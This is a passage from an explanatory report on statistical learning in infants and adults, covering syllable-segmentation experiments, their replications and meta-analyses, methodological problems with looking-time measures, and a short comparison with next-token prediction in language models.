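# Statistical learning in infants and adults, and how it compares with sequence learning in language models

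## What is statistical learning?

Statistical learning is the ability to pick up regularities in a stream of input from exposure alone, without instruction, labels or reward. The stream can consist of syllables, tones, pictures or actions. In the simplest case, the learner picks up which elements tend to follow which. Psychologists have studied it in adults, infants and other animals, most intensively since 1996, when Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported that eight-month-olds could find recurring groups of syllables in two minutes of unbroken artificial speech. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn from the order of elements in a sequence, and researchers have begun to give people and models the same sequences and compare the results.

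Research on statistical learning began with the problem of how children find words in speech. Spoken words mostly run together, without the spaces that separate printed words, and the gaps that do occur are misleading. *Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017) gives two English examples. "Where are you?" can be spoken without an acoustic break, while "cookie" has an obvious break in the middle. An infant who treated every break as a word boundary would hear "Where are you?" as one word and "cookie" as two.

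Other cues to word boundaries give limited help, and *Experiments on the segmentation of an artificial speech analogue* (Hayes and Clark, 1970) discusses several. Stress marks word boundaries in languages that always stress the first syllable, but a listener needs to know a good deal of English grammar before the stress rules of English are useful. The sound "ng" can end an English word but never begin one, but most sounds can do both. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) points out that parents rarely speak one word at a time, and that a child who heard a long word on its own still could not know whether it was one word or several. Listeners must also keep up with fluent speech, which arrives at three or four syllables a second.

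Sounds are easier to predict within a word than across the boundary between two words. An English speaker who hears *ele-* expects *-phant*, but almost anything may come after *elephant*. A learner who kept track of which sounds follow which could therefore guess where the boundaries are without knowing what any word means.

### Measuring how well one syllable predicts another

Suppose an artificial language has three words, *kori*, *sari* and *nume*, and a listener hears this:

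ko ri sa ri nu me nu me sa ri nu me

There are twelve syllables and eleven neighbouring pairs. The most common measure in this field is the **transitional probability**, the conditional probability that Y comes next given X:

P(Y given X) = count of XY ÷ count of X

The syllable *ri* occurs three times and *nu* follows it twice, so the transitional probability from *ri* to *nu* is 2/3. The **backward transitional probability** runs the other way. It is the probability that X came before, given Y:

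P(X before Y) = count of XY ÷ count of Y

Of the three occurrences of *ri*, only one has *ko* in front of it, so the backward transitional probability of *ko ri* is 1/3, although *ko* predicts *ri* perfectly in the forward direction. The **joint probability** is how often the pair occurs among all pairs, with no adjustment for how common X or Y is:

P(XY) = count of XY ÷ count of all pairs

**Surprisal** belongs to a single event and depends on who was predicting. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what came next:

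surprisal = −log₂ P(what came next)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event that the predictor gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and an event that it gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. The last column below assumes a predictor that uses only the transitional probabilities of the string.

| Pair | Position | Count | Transitional probability | Backward transitional probability | Joint probability | Surprisal of second syllable (bits) |
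|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ko ri | inside a word | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| sa ri | inside a word | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0 |
| nu me | inside a word | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ri nu | across a boundary | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| ri sa | across a boundary | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| me nu | across a boundary | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| me sa | across a boundary | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

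(The last *me* has no successor. Leaving it out of the count would raise the two *me* rows from 0.33 to 0.50, an edge effect that hardly matters in a stream of hundreds of syllables.)

A listener who split the string wherever the transitional probability fell below 1 would recover exactly the three words. A listener who relied on joint probability would make mistakes, because *ri nu*, which is not part of any word, occurs twice as often as the word *ko ri*. Backward transitional probability is also higher for *ri nu* than for *ko ri*, because two of the words end in *ri*. If those words shared a beginning instead, the forward measure would be the misleading one. An experimenter can therefore build a stream in which the measures disagree and see which one matches a listener's choices.

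### How researchers test for it

An experiment usually begins with a familiarisation stream, a continuous sequence that the participant hears or watches, and ends with a test on short items. With the string above, *nume* would be a **word**, a unit that recurred. *Rinu* would be a **part-word**, a sequence that the listener heard but that straddles two units. *Kome* would be a **nonword**, because *me* never followed *ko*. To reject a nonword, a listener needs only some memory of which syllables followed which. Telling words from part-words is harder, because the listener heard both.

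Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they listen. *Use of Statistical and Acoustic Cues for Speech Segmentation*, a 2025 study of French-learning seven-month-olds and French-speaking adults, uses a typical set-up. The infant sits on a caregiver's lap in a sound-attenuated booth, with a green light in front and a red light on either side. Once the infant looks at the blinking green light, the experimenter makes one of the red lights flash until the infant has looked away for two seconds. During familiarisation, the sound keeps playing regardless of where the infant looks. The caregiver and experimenter listen to music through headphones so that neither can influence the infant. In tests of this type, the infant then controls the sound, because an item repeats only for as long as the infant keeps facing the flashing light. Researchers count this looking time as listening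 time.

If infants listen longer to one kind of item than to another, they can tell the two apart. Researchers usually expect a **novelty preference**, longer listening to the unfamiliar items, and take it as a sign that the infant recognised the familiar ones. But the preference can also go the other way. According to a widely used account, infants prefer a stimulus they have only partly taken in, and turn to something new once they have finished with it. The evidence for that early familiarity preference is weak. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* reports a novelty preference after long exposure but no familiarity preference after short exposure. This uncertainty matters because a researcher who accepts a preference in either direction as success has two chances of finding one.

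A null result is even harder to interpret. *Untangling brain and behavioural measures of visual statistical learning*, a 2026 study that followed infants over time, found no reliable preference in looking times for either novel or familiar pairs of images at any of three time points. The infants may have learned nothing, or some may have preferred the novel pairs and others the familiar ones, so that their preferences cancelled out in the average.

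Adults can take a **forced-choice test**, in which they hear two items and pick the one that belongs to the stream. Guessing gives 50%. The score depends heavily on the wrong item, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what that item was. *PARSER*, a paper on a computer model of word segmentation, describes an early experiment with an artificial language in which adults chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong item contained no pair of syllables that the language allowed, and 65% when it did contain one. Even a high score shows only that one item sounded more familiar than the other. The listener may have stored the item as a unit or merely noticed that its syllables go together.

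People who have learned nothing can still score well above or below chance if they consistently prefer certain sounds. Hayes and Clark gave their 40-question test to a person who had never heard the artificial language, and that person scored 10, when guessing should produce 20. The standard remedy is to give half the participants a second language with the opposite statistics, so that a preference for particular sounds isn't mistaken for learning.

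### The idea before 1996

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already measured how well people predict sequences. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and gave the correct letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%, counting spaces as characters. The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where predictability should drop. In another experiment, the first guess was right 80 times in 100 when the person knew the preceding 100 letters. Without any preceding letters, the best possible guesser would have been right about 18 times in 100.

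Shannon also supplied most of the mathematics. His conditional probability of a letter, given the block of letters before it, is the transitional probability with a longer X. His N-gram entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the true probabilities and sees the previous N−1 letters. For a 26-letter alphabet without spaces, it is 4.70 bits per letter if all letters are equally likely, 4.14 if the predictor knows how common each letter is, and 3.56 if it also sees one preceding letter. Shannon estimated that with up to 100 letters of context, the entropy of ordinary literary English falls to around one bit per letter. He also tested prediction in reverse. Guessing the letter before a known stretch of text felt much harder, but 66 of 101 first guesses were right, nearly as many as the 70 in the forward direction. The people tested already knew English, so the results show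 that they had statistical knowledge of it but not how they acquired that knowledge.

Four years later the linguist Zellig Harris proposed a procedure for finding boundaries from predictability. Hayes and Clark work through his example, the sentence "He's clever", which he wrote in phonemes (the distinct speech sounds of a language) as *hiyzklever*. Harris asked speakers how many different phonemes could follow each opening stretch. Nine could follow *h*, 14 could follow *hi*, and 29 could follow *hiy*. The count was 29 again after *hiyz*, then fell to 11 after *hiyzk* and 7 after *hiyzkl*. Harris put boundaries where the count peaked, which divides *hiy.z.klever* into "he", "is" and "clever". The count doesn't include how often each continuation occurs, so it is cruder than transitional probability. Harris meant the procedure for linguists analysing an unfamiliar language by questioning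 informants, and he made no claim about infants.

Hayes and Clark asked whether ordinary listeners could do something similar by ear. They proposed a "clustering mechanism" that would detect strong correlations between neighbouring sounds inside words and weak ones across word boundaries, without help from pauses or meanings. To avoid accidental cues from a human voice, they used a computer to generate the "speech" from square waves, which sounded like a poor organ or oboe. Each artificial phoneme lasted 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Each word had six or eight phonemes, and the language consisted of four words played in random order without pauses.

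Participants listened for about 45 minutes. (Aslin and Saffran recalled it in 2025 as a few minutes.) They then heard pairs of sequences with pauses added, either at the true word boundaries or two phonemes too early, and chose the one that sounded more like what they had heard. Every wrong unit had occurred in the stream, so the test compared what were later called words and part-words. More people scored above 20 out of 40 than below, a statistically significant difference, but nobody came close to a perfect score. In a second experiment, listeners segmented a language with 16 phonemes but failed with two languages that had only four. Hayes and Clark had predicted this, because when a language has few phonemes, each one appears in many combinations and predicts its neighbours less well.

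Hayes and Clark found a small effect in adults after a long exposure. They acknowledged that this made the mechanism plausible in children but did not show that children have it, and they called for the same experiment with children about a year old. Wolff (1975) took up their work and Harris's, but Saffran, Aslin and Newport were the first to run the infant experiment. They modeled it on Hayes and Clark's study, replacing the tones with syllables, and took the name "statistical learning" from *Statistical Language Learning*, a book on computational linguistics by Eugene Charniak.

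### What else the name covers

The term has since come to cover more kinds of learning. Saffran (2024), in *Statistical Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, applies it to tracking patterns in the environment generally. Examples include infants learning the sound categories of their language from how often each sound occurs, infants working out which word goes with which object over many ambiguous scenes, and viewers noticing which shapes appear side by side. In 2019 Frost, Armstrong and Christiansen, in *Statistical Learning Research*, reported that the field had no agreed formal definition. A panel at a 2017 conference in Bilbao had tried and failed to agree on one, with some participants holding that all learning is statistical learning. Research on "implicit learning" had investigated much the same ability since the 1960s, for instance by having people memorise letter strings that followed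 hidden rules. In machine learning, the phrase refers to methods for fitting models to data, so Frost and colleagues had to exclude several engineering journals from their literature search. This report uses the term in its narrower psychological sense and considers only regularities in sequences.

### Language models

A language model is a program that performs Shannon's guessing task, except that it gives a probability to every possible continuation instead of naming one. It predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the task is called **next-token prediction**. During training, the model predicts tokens throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the surprisal of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already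 contains the right answers. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, but the model's predictions can still adapt to patterns in its **context**, the text it has received so far. Researchers distinguish **in-weights learning**, which training stores in the parameters, from **in-context learning**, which happens while the parameters stay fixed. In-context learning depends partly on circuits called induction heads, which look up what followed the current token earlier in the context. Saffran takes the grammatical text that large language models produce as support for the view that ordinary language contains exceptionally rich statistical cues, but she adds that how far human learners can use those cues is an open question.

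## Can infants and adults find words from syllable statistics alone?

Saffran, Aslin and Newport published two papers on word segmentation in 1996, one about infants and one about adults. The infant paper, *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, is better known, with more than 7,700 citations according to Aslin and Saffran. It reports two experiments, each with 24 eight-month-olds growing up with American English.

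### The infant experiments

The artificial language in the first experiment had four words: *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*. A speech synthesiser spoke each word 45 times in random order, in a monotone female voice, at 4.5 syllables a second. The stream lasted two minutes and had no pauses or stresses. Each of the twelve syllables belonged to only one word, so within a word the next syllable was always the same, a transitional probability of 1.0. No word came twice in a row, so any of the other three could follow it, and the transitional probability between words was 0.33. Those probabilities were the only cue to where words began and ended.

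The infants then heard four test items on three trials each. For some infants, *tupiro* and *golabu* were words and *dapiku* and *tilado* were nonwords. The others had heard a different language, in which these were reversed. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had listened for 15 seconds. On average, infants listened for 7.97 seconds to words and 8.85 seconds to nonwords, and the two groups did not differ reliably.

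An infant could pass this test without finding any words, just by noticing one unfamiliar pair of syllables, because *da* never came before *pi* in the stream. The second experiment ruled this out. Its words were *pabiku*, *tibudo*, *golatu* and *daropi*, and the test compared *pabiku* and *tibudo* with two part-words, *pigola* and *tudaro*. Infants heard *pi-go-la* whenever *golatu* followed *daropi*, so both pairs of syllables in *pigola* were familiar. The only sign that it was not a word was that *go* followed *pi* less reliably than syllables followed each other within words. To react differently to *pigola*, an infant had to have registered that some familiar transitions were more reliable than others.

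| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | words and nonwords | words and part-words |
| Links inside the words | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Links inside the other items | 0 and 0 | 0.33 and 1.0 |
| Listening time for words | 7.97 s | 6.77 s |
| Listening time for the other items | 8.85 s | 7.60 s |
| Result of the significance test | t(23) = 2.3, p < 0.04 | t(23) = 2.4, p < 0.03 |

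The infants listened longer to the part-words, by almost the same margin as for the nonwords. But they could have done this just by counting whole sequences. *Golatu* was only one of three words that could follow *daropi*, so the part-word *pigola* occurred about a third as often as the word *pabiku* and would have been less familiar. A 1998 follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, addressed this by matching the frequencies of the words and part-words.

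Both average differences are less than a second. In the first experiment, the t value implies that the difference between an infant's two listening times had a standard deviation of about 1.9 seconds. If these differences followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the infants listened longer to the words, the opposite of the group trend. The experiments therefore support a claim about eight-month-olds as a group but provide very little evidence about any one infant.

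Most theories at the time attributed language acquisition mainly to innate structure, because children master complex language quickly and the speech they hear seemed too incomplete to teach it to them. Saffran, Aslin and Newport argued that infants had turned out to be better learners than anyone had assumed, so it was premature to decide how much of their knowledge is innate. They did not claim to have refuted the innate view, and they suggested that what is innate might be a bias in how infants learn from statistics. They left open whether infants use this kind of learning only for language.

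The stream was harder to segment than the speech infants normally hear in one way and easier in another. It lacked the intonation and pauses that help listeners with real speech, but it was also very repetitive, with each word recurring every 2.7 seconds on average.

### The adult experiment and its replications

The adults in *Word Segmentation* (Saffran, Newport and Aslin, 1996) listened for much longer, 21 minutes, and then took a forced-choice test. They picked the word 76% of the time against nonwords and 65% against part-words. If a listener knows some of the answers and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 76% corresponds to knowing 52% of the answers, and 65% to knowing 30%. The adults did better on words whose syllables predicted one another more strongly.

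In the experiment, adults learned the words, found part-words harder to reject than nonwords, and learned words with high transitional probabilities best. The last finding is the most relevant to how people learn, because it links how much they learn to the statistic that supposedly drives learning.

Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues ran three replications of this experiment and published them in 2019. Only the first finding held up.

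| Finding of 1996 | Three replications (2019) |
|---|---|
| Adults choose words more often than chance | Yes in two, mixed in the third |
| Scores are higher against nonwords than against part-words | No such advantage |
| Scores are higher for words with high transitional probabilities | No such advantage |

FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps a public atlas of replications. Its entry for the adult study, *Word Segmentation*, lists a single replication, by Murdock and colleagues (2018), and labels it "failed". The entry describes the evidence for segmentation as weak and mixed, and says that none of the item or condition effects replicated. This is probably the mixed result of the three, since the descriptions agree. The atlas alone would therefore understate the evidence that adults learn anything, though it represents the two finer-grained findings fairly.

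The missing advantages are a problem for the theory, but they don't show that foils and transitional probabilities make no difference. When people learn little, all their scores lie close to 50%, so a gap between two kinds of item is hard to detect. In *Evaluating unsupervised word segmentation in adults*, Ricketts and Hartshorne (2022) statistically pooled the results of 130 studies, with about 11,000 participants in total, in a meta-analysis. Adults performed above chance overall, and they did worse when the wrong answer was a part-word. This supports the second finding of 1996, even though the direct replications did not detect it.

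People also scored reliably lower when the predictive syllables were not next to each other, and when the test items were new sequences that only followed the pattern of the words, for instance with the same first and last syllables but a different one between them. For most of the other factors they examined, including the length of exposure, Ricketts and Hartshorne could not tell whether there was an effect, because the confidence intervals (the ranges of effect sizes compatible with the data) were mostly very wide. Bilingualism and word length were among the few exceptions, with estimated effects close enough to zero to suggest that they matter little.

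That leaves the theory poorly constrained. Ricketts and Hartshorne point out that many different learning procedures produce above-chance scores in an experiment like this one. Some tabulate transitional probabilities, while others compress the input into stored pieces or train a small neural network. These procedures differ in how fast they learn and in how much each change to the language should help or hurt, but more than a hundred studies have not measured these quantities precisely.

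### Pooling the infant studies

Laboratories usually test only a few dozen infants at a time, so a single replication provides little evidence. Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, pooled 68 results from 20 papers, covering 1,454 infants between 4.5 and 11 months old. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the average listening times, divided by the standard deviation. A positive g means infants listened longer to the nonwords or part-words, and a negative g means they listened longer to the words. They singled out 17 "conceptual replications", which stayed close to the 1996 procedure and added no other cue to the word boundaries.

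| Experiments | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, nonword test | 1 | 0.40 | |
| 1996, part-word test | 1 | 0.38 | |
| Conceptual replications | 17 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| … with synthetic speech | 11 | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| … with natural speech | 6 | 0.02 | −0.36 to 0.41 |
| Whole literature | 68 | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| … with synthetic speech | 38 | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
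| … with natural speech | 30 | −0.05 | −0.2 to 0.06 |

The effect in the replications is about half the original size and only just distinguishable from zero. The average for the whole literature is not distinguishable from zero, but this is weaker evidence against the ability than it seems, because the 68 results include experiments designed to test its limits. In 16 of them, another cue, such as word stress, conflicted with the transitional probabilities. These conflicts do not explain the low average, however. To Black and Bergmann's surprise, the effect was no larger when the other cues agreed with the probabilities than when they conflicted.

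The voice did matter. Infants reliably preferred the unfamiliar items when a computer had produced the speech, but showed no reliable preference when a person had recorded it. The "natural speech" was still an artificial language, but with recorded syllables. For the close replications, the natural-speech estimate rests on six experiments, and its interval is wide enough to include the original effect. For the literature as a whole, the estimate rests on 30 experiments, and the upper limit of its interval is 0.06. The evidence for this type of learning is therefore strongest for computer-generated speech, which infants don't hear at home.

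Black and Bergmann thought it unlikely that infants can use transitional probabilities only in synthetic speech. Recorded syllables are acoustically more complex, even when the speaker keeps to a monotone. Infants may need longer to process them, so some may still prefer the familiar words when others already prefer the part-words, and these preferences would cancel out in the average. The averages can't confirm this, but they vary far more between experiments than sampling error would produce.

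Small samples make these results harder to interpret. The median experiment tested 22 infants. Black and Bergmann calculate that if the true effect is 0.21, an experiment of that size has a 16% chance of a statistically significant result, and an 80% chance would require 180 infants. Even an effect as large as the original would require 53. These calculations are somewhat pessimistic because they use the variation in listening times between infants, while the test compares each infant with itself, and that within-infant difference varied less in the 1996 study. Accounting for this reduces the 53 to a little under 40. Even with this correction, most laboratories would miss a real effect of the size found in the replications.

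Because the studies had a low chance of success, many failures may also have gone unpublished, which would make the published average too high. Black and Bergmann checked for this in two ways. They tested whether the least precise studies reported the largest effects, and found no significant sign of it. They also used a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values are distributed. When an effect is real, values far below 0.05 outnumber those just under it, and when there is no effect the distribution is flat. The curve was flat for the close replications, but it included only six significant values, probably too few to be informative. The 34 significant values from the whole literature showed the pattern of a real effect, so an average close to zero can evidently include experiments in which infants did learn.

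Five years later, Isbilen and Christiansen (2022), in *Statistical Learning of Language*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a broader set of studies, which covered 25 years of work with infants, children and adults on learning words and other patterns. They found robust learning in infants for syllables, words and other spoken material, and larger effects when learners had several cues at once. But they also found significant publication bias, which Black and Bergmann had not, so the average effect in these studies is probably inflated.

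Isbilen and Christiansen then asked whether learning improves with longer exposure and with stronger transitional probabilities, as nearly every theory predicts. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and for these questions the factors favoured neither hypothesis. This result is inconclusive, so it does not contradict core assumptions of the field, although Isbilen and Christiansen say it does. After 25 years, researchers had still not decisively tested the theory's most basic prediction, partly because they used a narrow range of simple languages and seldom varied the strength of the probabilities much.

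The infant data continue to accumulate. The public database *Statistical word segmentation*, which Bergmann curates, now lists 103 experiments from 31 papers.

### When other cues point elsewhere

The French study *Use of Statistical and Acoustic Cues for Speech Segmentation* shows how much finding words can depend on cues other than syllable statistics. Its artificial language consisted of four two-syllable words with transitional probabilities of 1.0, built from recorded syllables. Loud and soft syllables alternated in one version of the stream, and long and short syllables alternated in the other. Listeners tend to hear a loud syllable as the start of a group and a long syllable as the end of one, and the experimenters arranged the words so that this tendency would put the boundaries in the wrong places. They also faded the stream in over ten seconds so that listeners could not use its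 first syllable to find the boundaries.

The 24 adults followed the rhythm in both versions, even though the syllable statistics were as clear as they could be. The infants, aged six to seven months, followed the statistics when loudness varied but not when length did. The loudness result is some evidence against the idea that infants can use transitional probabilities only in synthetic speech, though it comes from only one of the two versions.

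The same paper reviews earlier results with French-learning infants. At eight months, they could segment a stream of three-syllable words, but they could segment a mix of two- and three-syllable words only if the stream also contained *maman*, a word they already knew. The four words in the 1996 study were all three syllables long, which may have made the task easier than it looks, because an infant who had found one boundary could in principle have found the rest by rhythm.

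### Does it matter which items infants prefer?

Black and Bergmann counted longer listening to words as a negative effect, which lowered their averages. Many infant researchers would object, because infants who consistently listen longer to words can evidently tell them from part-words.

Bergmann, Rabagliati and Tsuji, in *What's in a looking time?*, set out both sides of this dispute. The case for accepting either direction rests on Hunter and Ames's 1988 account of infant preferences, mentioned earlier. On that account, preferences should shift from familiar to novel as exposure gets longer, the task gets easier and infants get older. Unreported details could also affect the direction. Infants in a noisy laboratory might take longer to learn the words in the same stream than infants in a soundproof booth, so the first group could show a familiarity preference and the second a novelty preference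 even though both had learned the words.

Graf Estes (2012), in *Infants Generalize Representations of Statistically Segmented Words*, reasons this way. She played 11-month-olds an artificial language in a woman's voice for five and a half minutes, then tested half of them with the same voice and half with a man's. The infants who heard the man's voice still recognised the words, and she inferred from the direction of their preferences that the change of voice had made the task harder. This is plausible, since other studies have found that younger infants often fail to recognise a word when the speaker changes. But the reasoning risks being circular if researchers infer a task's difficulty from the direction of the preference and then use that difficulty to explain the direction.

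The explanation is circular unless the direction of the preference can be predicted from something measured independently, and attempts to do so have mostly failed. Black and Bergmann found no effect of age. *Development of infants' segmentation of words from native speech* (Bergmann and Cristia, 2016) covers a much larger set of 168 experiments, in which 3,774 infants listened for words in their own language. These infants usually preferred the familiar words, with an average effect of 0.22, almost the same size as the 0.21 in the replications of the 1996 study but in the opposite direction. Neither age nor task difficulty predicted when infants would switch preference.

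On the opposing view, the rarer direction is probably a mistake. When a true effect is small and the measurements are noisy, an experiment will occasionally produce a significant result that points the wrong way, which is called a "sign error". If journals then publish significant results in both directions but leave out the null results between them, readers see two clusters of findings where there was only one weak effect. Bergmann and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of experiments in which infants learned abstract patterns, such as one syllable followed by another that repeats. Infants in those experiments usually preferred the novel pattern. Among the experiments that reported the opposite, the p-values had the flat distribution expected when there is no effect.

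In word segmentation studies with 22 infants and a true effect of 0.21, only about one in a hundred significant results would have the wrong sign. Low power alone therefore does not easily explain more than an occasional familiarity preference. The proportion with the wrong sign rises towards one half as the true effect approaches zero, and the estimates for natural speech are close to zero. It also rises if researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked.

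Averaging the sizes of the preferences without their signs would not solve the problem. Even infants who had learned nothing would show some difference in listening time by chance, and without signs these differences could not cancel out, so the average would be above zero whether or not anyone had learned. Black and Bergmann's choice to keep the sign is safer, though it underestimates learning if real preferences run in both directions. A researcher running a new experiment can avoid both problems by committing to a direction beforehand.

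A direct test of the Hunter and Ames account needs many more infants than one laboratory can recruit. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, is testing the account in its fifth project, which varies the infants' age, the complexity of the stimulus and how long they have had to become familiar with it. Lancaster University's part of the project runs from May 2025 to August 2026, according to its *ManyBabies 5* listing. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review the network's first decade in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They report that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that the methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot resolve.

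### What one person's score is worth

One such limitation is the noise in each individual's score. Adding participants makes a group average more precise but doesn't make any individual score more certain. The noise therefore hardly matters when testing whether people can learn from syllable statistics, but it is a serious problem for researchers who want to know whether good statistical learners also acquire language faster.

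On a forced-choice test with 40 questions, the length that Hayes and Clark used, people who guess will score 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. About 4% of them will score 26 or more. A person who has learned a little and would get 60% right in the long run will reach 26 only about one time in three. A researcher who calls everyone with 26 or more a "learner" will therefore miss most people like this and include a few who learned nothing.

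Reliability measures how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people:

reliability = variance of true ability ÷ (variance of true ability + variance of error)

On a 40-question test, the score of someone who gets 60% right in the long run varies by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points. If people's true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, reliability is about 0.5, meaning that about half of the variation in scores is noise. If true abilities vary by only 4 points, reliability drops to about 0.2. A task can therefore show clearly that people learn and still be useless for ranking them, because they all learn about equally well.

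Low reliability also makes real relationships harder to detect. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If statistical learning and vocabulary growth truly correlated at 0.5 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation would be 0.25. A study with a few dozen participants could easily miss a correlation of that size, so a null result would provide little evidence about whether statistical learning helps with language.

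Infants provide even less data. In 1996 each infant's score was the difference between two averages of six trials, and any trial could end early if the infant's attention shifted to something else in the booth. In principle, doubling the number of questions raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67. But every question also plays a part-word, so the part-words gradually become familiar during a long test, and few infants will sit through that many questions.

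Another remedy is to measure learning while the stream is playing. *Words and Meters*, a 2025 study of infants between six and nine months old, did this using neural entrainment, which is brain activity that follows a rhythm in the input. Infants whose brain activity tracked the hidden words more strongly also tended to score higher on a measure of rhythmic ability. Pure noise would correlate with rhythmic ability only by chance, so the result suggests that the neural measure picks up some real differences between infants. Finding out how stable those differences are would require a second recording of the same infants.

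## Do learners track conditional probability, joint probability or frequency?

In the 1996 infant study, words had higher transitional probabilities than part-words but were also about three times as frequent, so the infants could have been responding to either difference.

### Matching the frequencies

Aslin, Saffran and Newport removed the difference in frequency between words and part-words in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. They kept the four words of the part-word experiment but played *golatu* and *daropi* 90 times each and *pabiku* and *tibudo* 45 times each in a three-minute stream. *Daropi* followed *golatu* 45 times, each time forming the part-word *tudaro*, so the infants heard *tudaro* exactly as often as the word *pabiku*.

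The stream contained 270 words, which makes 810 syllables and 809 neighbouring pairs.

| Item | Pair | Count of first syllable | Count of pair | Transitional probability | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pabiku* (word) | pa bi | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| *pabiku* (word) | bi ku | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| *tudaro* (part-word) | tu da | 90 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| *tudaro* (part-word) | da ro | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.111 |

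Thirty infants listened for an average of 6.78 seconds to words and 7.36 seconds to part-words, a small but reliable difference. The frequency of the whole sequences cannot explain it, because the infants had heard both kinds equally often.

The last row of the table allows another explanation, which Aslin, Saffran and Newport raised themselves. The pair *da ro* occurred twice as often as any pair in *pabiku*, so the infants may have reacted to a frequent pair and not to a weak transition. But the infants listened longer to *tudaro*, which counts against this. A learner who only counted pairs would have found *tudaro* more familiar, and infants had listened longer to unfamiliar items in 1996, so such a learner should have listened longer to *pabiku*. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that infants prefer novelty, and later studies have not made the direction of preference easy to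 predict. An infant who counted pairs and preferred familiar items would also have listened longer to *tudaro*.

Better matching would not have solved the problem completely. Transitional probability is in effect joint probability divided by the frequency of the first syllable, so if two pairs have the same joint probability but different transitional probabilities, their first syllables must differ in frequency. In the 1998 stream, every syllable of *tudaro* occurred 90 times and every syllable of *pabiku* 45 times. Whether this difference matters depends on whether infants track the frequency of single elements.

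### Joint and conditional probability in pictures

József Fiser and Richard Aslin applied the same method to shapes. In *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes* (2001), adults watched a series of scenes, each containing several shapes, without being told what to look for. Certain shapes always appeared together in a fixed arrangement. The adults learned how often single shapes appeared, which arrangements were common and how well one shape predicted another. In *Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Temporal Structure from Visual Shape Sequences*, adults saw shapes one after another. They recognised the more frequent sequences, which requires only joint probability. When joint probabilities were equal, they could still use conditional probabilities.

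In *Statistical learning of new visual feature combinations by infants* (2002), Fiser and Aslin showed nine-month-olds scenes in which some pairs of shapes were more common than others. As a result, shapes from different pairs appeared side by side as often as the members of the rarer true pairs did. The infants looked longer at the true pairs, whose members predicted each other better, than at these accidental pairs. They also looked longer at pairs that had appeared more often, so they seem to have preferred the familiar here. A learner who preferred the familiar and only counted shapes should have favoured the accidental pairs, because their shapes were more common. The 1998 study lacked this check, so the result strengthens the case for conditional probability, although it concerns shapes arranged in space and not a stream of syllables.

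Marcovitch and Lewkowicz (2009), in *Sequence learning in infancy*, tried to measure the two statistics separately. They showed 96 infants a sequence of coloured shapes that grew larger on a screen. Another 79 infants became fussy or lost interest before the end. Shape A led to B or D equally often, and AB and AD each made up 40% of the pairs. C always led to D and E always led to F, but CD and EF each made up only 10%. This made AB frequent but unreliable, and CD rare but reliable. The test compared both AB and CD with AF and FE, which the infants had hardly ever seen.

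| Age | Infants who looked longer at AF and FE than at AB | Infants who looked longer at AF and FE than at CD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 17 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| 4.5 months | 22 of 33 | 25 of 33 |
| 8.5 months | 25 of 31 | 20 of 31 |

The differences were reliable at the two older ages. Marcovitch and Lewkowicz concluded that infants track pair frequency and conditional probability independently from 4.5 months, but their comparisons didn't separate the two statistics. Both AF and FE were rarer and less predictable than either AB or CD, so an infant who tracked either statistic alone would have found AB and CD more familiar. The experiment shows that infants of this age learn which shapes go together, but not which statistic they use.

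One of its null results is more useful. Infants showed no reliable difference between AF and FE, although A was about eight times as common as E, so they may not have been tracking single shapes at all. If the same is true of syllables, the remaining difference in syllable frequency in the 1998 stream matters less. *Structuring the World* describes a comparison of species that also suggests infants don't track single shapes. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues gave honeybees, human adults and infants the same kind of displays. Adults remained sensitive to the frequency of single shapes, but infants did not. Bees learned the single-shape frequencies first and then which shapes occurred together, but never showed that they had learned conditional probabilities. Evidently, an animal can learn which things often occur together without also learning conditional probabilities.

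### Forward or backward?

The 1998 result is equally compatible with backward transitional probability. *Tu* came before 45 of the 90 occurrences of *da*, so the backward probability of *tu da* is 0.5, the same as its forward probability. Within words, both probabilities are 1.0.

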